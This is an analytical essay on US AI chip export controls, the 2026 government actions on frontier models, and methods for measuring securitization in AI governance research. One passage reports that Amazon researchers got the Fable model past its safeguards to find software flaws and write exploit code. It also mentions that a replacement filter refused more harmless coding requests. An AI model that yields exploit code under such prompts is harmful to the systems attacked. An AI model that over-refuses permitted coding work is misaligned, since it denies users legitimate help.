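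In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which CSET noted Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS also added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that this kept buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the main restriction covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more. A lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Sellers of chips in that tier had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

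Nvidia designed the H20 after this revision. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400. If its silicon is the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, so the other test doesn't cover it either. Yet the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100 does, which helps in running a finished model. Nvidia could increase this speed because BIS had set its limits with training in mind and didn't measure it.

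The 2023 revision also covered more countries and applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so that they couldn't avoid the controls by building data centres abroad. They could still rent computing power in data centres owned by other companies.

### From a worldwide licence to a tariff

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Most other countries faced a cap equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, unless they or their companies qualified for more, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule also added the weights of the most powerful closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) to the control list. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025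 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) recounts. BIS formally rescinded it eighteen months later.

Decisions about individual chips were less consistent. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200. That chip has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory, so its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS began to review H200 applications case by case in January 2026, and the government collected its share through a 25 percent tariff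 on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But Beijing restricted imports, and by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending its approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether it would resume.

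The same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the rental gap. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media because it did not think they posed the same threat. It also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient was an American company, because it saw a high risk of diversion there.

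At the start of December 2026, a Chinese company could rent a few hundred advanced chips abroad without anyone needing a licence. For more than that, the data centre needed American permission. To buy H200s for use in China, the company needed approval from both the American and Chinese governments, and Nvidia had to resume shipping them.

### Reasons for the controls

BIS justified the 2022 rule mainly on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and improve electronic warfare, and to monitor its own citizens. The 2026 rule added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to these concerns.

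Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rules, at a summit held by SCSP, the private successor to the national commission on AI. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced chips it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) described the rules as the new approach that Sullivan had previewed. Seeking the largest possible lead is a reason to refuse almost every buyer, including genuine hospitals and shopping sites that could be allowed to buy American chips if the only goal were to keep them out of Chinese weapons.

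A third motive was the expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in a commentary for The Wire China that criticizes the race story, cite reports that the Biden administration built the controls partly to reach AGI before China. This motive probably explains the later rules better than the first ones, which were already in force when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Transformer reports that senior officials grew more concerned about AGI after that release.

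People who worry about AI safety had two reasons of their own for supporting the controls. The first was that if Chinese developers are a year behind, American developers can spend some of that year on testing without losing the lead, though nothing in the chip rules requires them to. The second was that chips give governments a way to control AI development. Advanced chips are easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy, because only a few factories make them and large numbers of them need a building and a great deal of electricity. A government that knows where the chips are knows roughly who can train the largest models, and can attach conditions to chip sales. The 2026 rule makes suppliers find out who is really using a data centre, which a future safety regulator would also want to know. Governments will have less of this control, though, if the export rules lead China to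 build a supply chain that the United States can't see.

### Did they work?

Fewer advanced chips reached China than its companies wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies could also rent chips legally, which was possibly easier than smuggling them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* describes how Megaspeed, one of several such rental firms, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

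China was slow to produce substitutes in quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three times that many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Beijing refused to let most of them in even though Chinese companies were short of computing power, which suggests that it was willing to give up a lot of computing power to reduce China's dependence on American suppliers. The refusal doesn't show whether the controls created this determination or only strengthened it, since China was already subsidizing its chip industry before 2022.

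The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to determine, because nobody can observe how far behind the same companies would have been with unlimited chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The commentary in The Wire China describes DeepSeek's V3 and an earlier model from Zhipu as matching Western frontier performance. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally until October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence of a loophole in the first version of the rule than of the controls' failure, which it is often cited to prove. The seven-month gap doesn't prove that the controls succeeded either, because Chinese developers also had far less capital. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft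 alone put into OpenAI.

There is hardly any public evidence on whether the controls serve their stated military purpose. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, so it could probably get enough smuggled chips even if the controls held back commercial developers. The controls seem better suited to preserving a lead in frontier AI than to the military purpose that BIS put first in 2022.

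### Anthropic against Nvidia

Anthropic and Nvidia, the two companies most associated with the dispute, both present their positions as patriotic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, as Transformer reports. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies expand their own AI quickly, deny rivals the key chips, and later offer them a share of the benefits in return for political change. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, as saying in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our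 country". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, similarly argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. But they also disagree on substance, and much of that disagreement is about timing. If AI that could decide the balance of power is only a few years away, a delay of months may matter much more than a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry in 2035. If such AI is decades away, the controls give up a market and encourage a rival in exchange for a temporary lead.

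Beijing's conduct in 2026 counts against Nvidia's argument. Washington offered the H200 and China turned most of the chips away, so easing the controls was not enough to keep Chinese companies on American hardware. Nvidia could fairly reply that Beijing had learned from four years of restrictions, and again from the reversals over the H20, not to rely on an American supplier.

### Routine or extraordinary?

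By the Copenhagen School's test, most of this looks like ordinary government. BIS acted under a statute that Congress passed four years earlier, published its rules, and expected to process about 1,600 extra licence applications a year because of the new list entries. It received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule and answered them at length. It also changed the formula for measuring chips, partly because commenters found it unclear.

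BIS cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions when it declined to use a procedure that would have required public comment before it controlled chipmaking tools. When companies complained, it replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. It added that the 2018 act allowed it to impose controls without proposing them first, and that it had issued most of its rules this way before the reforms of the 2010s. Because the agency has claimed urgency many times, under a law that permits it, the claim is weak evidence of a break with normal politics. On the Paris School's view, though, routine licensing can itself be securitization. The 2026 rule extended that routine to private firms by making data-centre operators investigate their customers.

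The clearest departures from normal procedure came in 2025 and 2026, and several of them loosened the controls. Taking a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue came close to charging for an export licence, and the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. The November 2026 rule instead tightened the controls, and BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "unprecedented" in remarks that TechSpot quotes, and took it as a sign that the White House had overruled the Commerce Department.

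These episodes suggest that Washington had not accepted Chinese access to advanced chips as a threat to national survival. A government that had accepted this threat would probably not allow H200 sales in return for a 25 percent tariff.

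## How far has AI policy become a national-security matter?

Chip controls cover hardware, but from October 2024 American officials also brought security agencies into decisions about AI models themselves, including who tests them, who may use them and when a company can release them. Whether this amounts to securitization depends, in each case, on who declared a threat and to what, whose agreement they needed, and whether the government then used a power that people would normally refuse it. In March 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht saw little securitization of AI, but fifteen months later the US Commerce Department forced a company to withdraw its two most advanced models.

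### A memorandum, two new names and a plan

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to treat foreign spying on American AI companies as a top intelligence priority. The threat it described was that rivals would overtake the United States, and its audience was agencies that Biden already commanded. Companies could volunteer their models for testing, and their main point of contact would be the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would run classified tests of what models could do in cyberattacks.

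The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. It stayed in the science ministry and still had no power to make a company hand over a model.

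In June Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed his department's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which is close to a call for desecuritization. Yet most of the work he left the center concerned security, including testing models for hacking and biological-weapons risks and checking foreign ones for hidden back doors.

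The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called American technological dominance "a national security imperative", but most of its recommendations were about removing regulations, building data centres and selling American AI to allies. A securitization scholar might count faster environmental approvals for data centres as an exception made in the name of security, although governments also grant such exceptions to ordinary industries.

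### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June executive order to that announcement. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal. Trump was due to sign a first draft of the order in May but pulled it hours before the ceremony, out of concern that security oversight could slow American firms competing with China.

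Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, the government tests models' hacking abilities by a classified method, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", whom they can choose together with officials. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Another article in Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a supporting statute, and the order invokes none.

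The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as broadly continuing the government's voluntary approach, with an apparent shift from AI safety towards AI security. The shift is clearer in who does the work. A civilian institute was the companies' main contact in 2024, but in 2026 the head of an intelligence agency set the threshold by a secret test, and the order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the process. A Copenhagen School reader would find little to object to in a request that companies may refuse, but the Paris School regards this kind of transfer of routine judgement to security professionals as the usual form of securitization.

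### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations to help them defend their own systems. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the treasury secretary.

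On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no details of the danger. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

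Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used this second ground to cover ordinary civilians in countries such as Canada, as well as intelligence agents in China.

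The Commerce Department also had to treat using a model from abroad as an export, even though the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which implies that some legislators thought it had none.

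The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this would probably not be enough. People can likewise reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet under the rules, giving a foreigner that version in the United States is not an export.

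It is harder to judge how dangerous the models were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though it adds that government testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the fear of foreign military intelligence. That fear would better justify keeping Mythos away from certain governments than banning Fable worldwide.

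On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued. Three days later Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June, eighteen days after the letter, the government lifted the controls. Users got Fable back on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and computing power to test them.

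This episode fits the theory poorly because there was hardly any audience. Lutnick named the threat in a private letter, and the public first heard of it from the company that received it. Kessler said that such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The attempt at persuasion came afterwards and went badly, as Democrats on the committee objected to policy by private letter and a Republican asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

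### Licensing without a statute

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the voluntary framework was a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described it as a de facto preapproval regime. Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress made the fullest case, arguing that the administration now decided what standards a new model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, all without authority from Congress. The June letter gave every other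 developer a reason to cooperate. Kessler came close to confirming this when he told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the framework.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether a participating company could also show its model to a foreign government. Conner's description fits the two June cases well. But nobody will know how voluntary the framework is until a large developer declines to take part.

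Several of these critics wanted the government to have more formal power over models. Rasser, a former head of CNAS's technology programme, proposed a statutory agency to review models' security risks, with emergency powers and protections against capture by industry. He argued that without such an agency, a company's untested claim about a competitor could decide what the public may use. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. Both were in effect asking for desecuritization, in which legislators would vote on the rules and companies could appeal.

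### An intelligence chief and the auditors

Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Days later he named director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to lead an AI task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force was to consult religious organizations and consumers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

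On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that by the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and each company would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

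An intelligence chief chairs this effort, but its methods come from company law and accounting. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. One aim of the controls is to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", a danger the companies' own products pose even without a foreign enemy. This makes the effort an example of riskification in Corry's sense.

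The NSA's reported request about cryptography research is harder to classify. In early December The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. In a joint statement on 5 December they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings.

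Officials did not publicly declare an emergency. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA has sought this kind of restraint before. In the early 1980s, American academics agreed to a voluntary scheme under which they sent it their cryptography papers before publication.

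### Still a business

In the same months, the government often treated AI as an industry to promote. It sold access to advanced chips for a share of the revenue and let Fable return to the market in less than three weeks. BIS asked Congress for 147 percent more enforcement money, but by July 2026 it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy", in which officials who opposed regulation intervened case by case without stating any rules. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that limits on American models could shift sales to Chinese competitors.

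Davutoğlu argues in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that commercial ownership of AI companies proves little, because Washington could reclassify their products as state capability without nationalizing them. On his account, it did so by testing the products, seeking early access to them and consulting the companies' executives about rivals. The events of June 2026 support this for the few most capable models. The argument applies less clearly to the rest of the industry, and it risks treating any contact between a company and a security agency as evidence of such a reclassification.

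### China and the European Union

China's central officials set goals for AI but depend on provinces and companies to pursue them. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argued that Beijing was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, businesses, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the regime's security made this framing persuasive. Zeng warned that securitization could also make policy inward-looking and damage the industry it was meant to build. Beijing's refusal to let its companies import most of their H200 chips fits that warning.

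Chinese policy also has a large commercial side. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment before offering the public any generative AI service that could influence opinion. "Security" here includes political control over a model's output. Review before release, which looked irregular in Washington, is therefore routine in China under a published rule. Comparing how "securitized" the two countries are requires first deciding what counts as normal in each.

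Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, described how security concerns were entering areas of European regulation that had mainly served commerce. Mügge considered it undecided whether AI's military importance should shape all AI regulation, and whether the alliance with the United States should outweigh Europe's wish for its own approach.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly answered the first question. It regulates AI mainly as a product-safety matter in a single market, and exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly because of the burden on companies. Security institutions have still gained a larger role in some member states. Germany, as LawAI noted, has established an AI Security Institute. On the second question, the American letter of 12 June gave Europeans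 a practical reason for caution, because it treated users in allied countries the same as users in China.

### Extraordinary, routine or borrowed

| Act | Threat named | Whose agreement it needed | Power used | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum, October 2024 | Rivals overtaking the United States | Federal agencies | President's authority over agencies | Routine |
| British renaming, February 2025 | Misuse by criminals and hostile states | Ministers | None new | Borrowed vocabulary |
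| American renaming, June 2025 | Little; officials stressed innovation | Commerce secretary | None new | Routine |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Losing the race | Federal agencies | Mostly deregulation | Borrowed vocabulary |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Agencies and willing developers | Secret threshold, voluntary access | Routine as written |
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, 12 June 2026 | Foreign military intelligence | Almost nobody outside Commerce | Worldwide licence to use a model | Extraordinary |
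| Accord, September 2026 | Models acting unexpectedly | Six companies | Voluntary pledges | Routine |
| Cryptography request, December 2026 | Weaknesses in encryption | Two companies | Reported request, no known compulsion | Unusual, short of extraordinary |

The withdrawal is harder to call routine than the chip rules, although Lutnick, like BIS, acted under a statute. BIS made its chip rules in public, whereas in June 2026 the department used a private letter to reverse its long-standing advice about remote access and immediately applied the new reading to one company. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also described this use of export control law as unprecedented.

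AI governance researchers are much more clearly connected to the routine acts than to the extraordinary one. The Congressional Research Service notes that parts of the June order resemble Biden's 2023 order, to which RAND staff had contributed drafts. The withdrawal apparently began with Amazon's security researchers, and no public evidence connects it to a think tank.

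## How can the securitization of the research field be measured?

No published study appears to show what share of AI governance research treats AI as a national-security threat, or how that share has changed since 2017. Scholars have mostly studied news articles and government documents, which are easier to collect. Bibliometric studies, which count and classify publications, cover AI governance and AI safety, but they sort papers by technical subject, institution or type of AI system. Foundations' grant records and many researchers' career details are public, but nobody seems to have combined them into a history of the field. Critics and defenders of the field therefore argue mainly from examples.

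### Races in the news

The counts covering the longest period come from CSET, one of the think tanks that critics have in mind. CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. The number of articles using the frame grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's national AI plan. CSET also coded why each article used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world, while a smaller but growing share used it to call for change or criticized the frame itself. These last two uses were more common in Defense One, which runs opinion pieces, than in Reuters.

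In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) extended the search to 7.9 million American news items, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They counted 1,702 uses of the competition frame, whose share again peaked in 2015 and then levelled off. Their software looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry", so it also caught ordinary business competition. Google was the organization these articles mentioned most, and more than a fifth of the uses came from PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases. The team also treated "existential risk" as a sign of a "killer robots" frame. That may be reasonable for newspapers, but in AI governance research the phrase usually refers to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, whether or not weapons are involved.

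Keyword searches also miss things. Imbrie and colleagues found one of their four frames in 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent. They then read a sample of 250 and found six that the search should have caught. Six in 250 is 2.4 percent, which implies about 3,000 missed articles in the whole collection, nearly as many as the search found. (With so small a sample, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,500.)

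### Government documents

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official American, European and Chinese texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To measure how closely two terms x and y are associated, they used normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

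Here P is the proportion of windows that contain a term, or both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. "Safety" was closest to "health" in the European texts (0.52), to "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and to "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). Guo and Zhang concluded that governments use "safety" to mean a certified product in Europe, a reliable system in the United States, and social order in China.

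The American result is weak because "robustness" and "reliability", the next closest term, each seem to occur only once in the American texts, perhaps in the same sentence. A word that occurs once falls into 15 overlapping windows, and the study records exactly 15 windows for each. The study is also based on the premise that these governments have securitized AI and examines why their rules still differ, so it can't be used as evidence that they did.

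Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, read 31 government documents published by the same three powers between 2015 and 2023, including the final report of the National Security Commission on AI. They focused on ontological security, a state's sense of having a stable identity, as opposed to its physical survival. All three governments described AI as a tool for solving problems and as a military capability, and presented its risks as manageable. Presenting risks this way is closer to riskification than to declaring an emergency. Two researchers each coded a different half of the documents and discussed unclear cases, but they did not report how often they would have agreed.

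Other recent work is more useful here for its methods than its results. *MDAF* (2026) used software to label what the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote about China, labelling the subject of a policy separately from the attitude and motive behind it. It could then trace how trade deficits and supply chains, once purely economic problems, became part of an "economic security" agenda. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used vocabulary statistics to sort AI policy documents by topic. No topic accounted for more than 16 percent of the AI diffusion rule, the worldwide chip-licensing scheme of January 2025. Such topic scores are of little help in identifying what a document is meant to protect, or from whom.

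### Closer to the researchers

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) is the study closest to the research field. It analysed 25 American texts from government, the press and expert organizations, including statements from the Center for AI Safety and Aschenbrenner's essay on superintelligence. It used 30 codes to separate a language of threats from a language of risks, a distinction close to Corry's between securitization and riskification. Government texts used both, depending on the department, and two of the 25 texts used neither. The expert organizations leaned towards macrosecuritization, presenting AI as a danger to all humanity.

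This counts somewhat against the claim that AI governance researchers adopted the state's view of security, though the sample is too small to settle it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also chose their government texts for discussing national security, technological risks or emerging threats. A sample chosen that way can show how people talk about AI as a danger, but not how often they do so.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) has the same limitation but does cover the field itself. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found 43. Some adapt deterrence or non-proliferation to AI. Others study the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control, or American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety. Scholars in the review mostly agreed that AI competition as a whole is not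 an arms race. Comparing AI with the bomb can thus support either rivalry or restraint, so the comparison alone is weak evidence of which one an author wants. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* (2025) applied securitization theory to 44 influential academic, policy and media documents and found three themes: opportunity, risk and control. It doesn't report separately on AI governance researchers.

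The bibliometric studies cover far more papers but address different questions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributed 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI to leading universities and 255 to leading companies, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. Policy and governance were a low priority for the companies. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorted studies by the kinds of AI system the Act regulates, such as predictive policing, which had 47 studies. Neither paper has an obvious category for research on Chinese chip production.

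### Choosing the papers

Researchers could fill this gap with a project of moderate size. They would first have to decide who belongs to the field, which could determine the answer. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers from a list of 35 laboratories and other groups, with some individual authors. The list includes the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge centre on existential risk, but also many technical groups that seldom write about states. *AI policy and strategy research*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts CSET and RAND among the top organizations. A sample from the first list would probably look less concerned with national security than one from the second.

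A fair design would use several lists of prominent organizations and report the result for each. It should also rebuild the lists for each year, because a current list leaves out groups that have closed or lost influence. Academic databases omit many think-tank reports, so the researchers would have to collect those from the organizations' websites. They could split credit for papers with authors at several institutions, as *Real-World Gaps* does, so that a report by two CSET analysts and one Oxford philosopher would count as two-thirds CSET and one-third Oxford.

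Researchers would also need a comparison group, such as papers on AI ethics or biosecurity from the same years. Americans in many fields wrote more about China after 2017. If AI governance papers changed no faster than the others, the cause probably lies outside the field.

### From a mention to a move

Keyword counts are a useful start because they take little effort and anyone can repeat them. But the word "security" also appears in the names of agencies, in "cybersecurity" and in authors' job titles. *Mainframes* uses the phrase "arms race" many times, partly to warn that the idea could lead great powers to neglect safety, so a keyword search would count it as an example of the framing it criticizes.

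To find securitizing moves, coders should record the threat, the referent object and the proposed measure separately, and quote the sentence that contains each. The invented sentences below all concern security, but only two contain a securitizing move.

| Invented sentence | Threat | Referent object | Proposed measure | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chinese factories made fewer advanced chips than planned." | None | None | None | Mention |
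| "Thieves could steal model weights, so developers should commission yearly audits." | Theft | Companies and the public | Routine audits | Riskification |
| "Talk of an arms race makes accidents more likely." | The race story itself | Public safety | None | Critique |
| "If China builds superintelligence first, America is finished, so the president must take over the laboratories now." | China's lead | The United States | Emergency seizure | National securitizing move |
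| "Superintelligence could kill everyone, so governments must shut down large training runs tonight." | The technology | Humanity | Emergency shutdown | Macrosecuritizing move |

Many real papers will be harder to code than these. An author may describe a mortal threat in the introduction but recommend better statistics in the conclusion. Another may summarize officials' fears without sharing them, so coders should also record whether authors are stating their own views. The codes follow the Copenhagen School and would miss much of what the Paris School studies, such as a dry technical report that helps an official write a licensing rule. Recording who commissioned each paper and which officials were briefed on it would catch some of that.

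At least two people should code the same papers independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading if what they are looking for is rare. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, built software for CSET that detects the competition frame, starting from articles that paid annotators had labelled by hand. The annotators found the frame in 942 of 14,072 articles about AI, or 6.7 percent, and agreed on 97 percent of the articles that two of them had read. But two people who each applied the label at random to 6.7 percent of articles would agree on about 87.5 percent.

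Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, kappa is about 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For single paragraphs, the annotators agreed 87 percent of the time, but the frame appeared in only about 7 percent of the paragraphs, so chance alone would produce nearly the same agreement. The labels can't have been random, because the best software learned to find 87 percent of the labelled paragraphs. The reported agreement may therefore be based on a different mix of texts. Publishing kappa alongside the percentage would have avoided this doubt.

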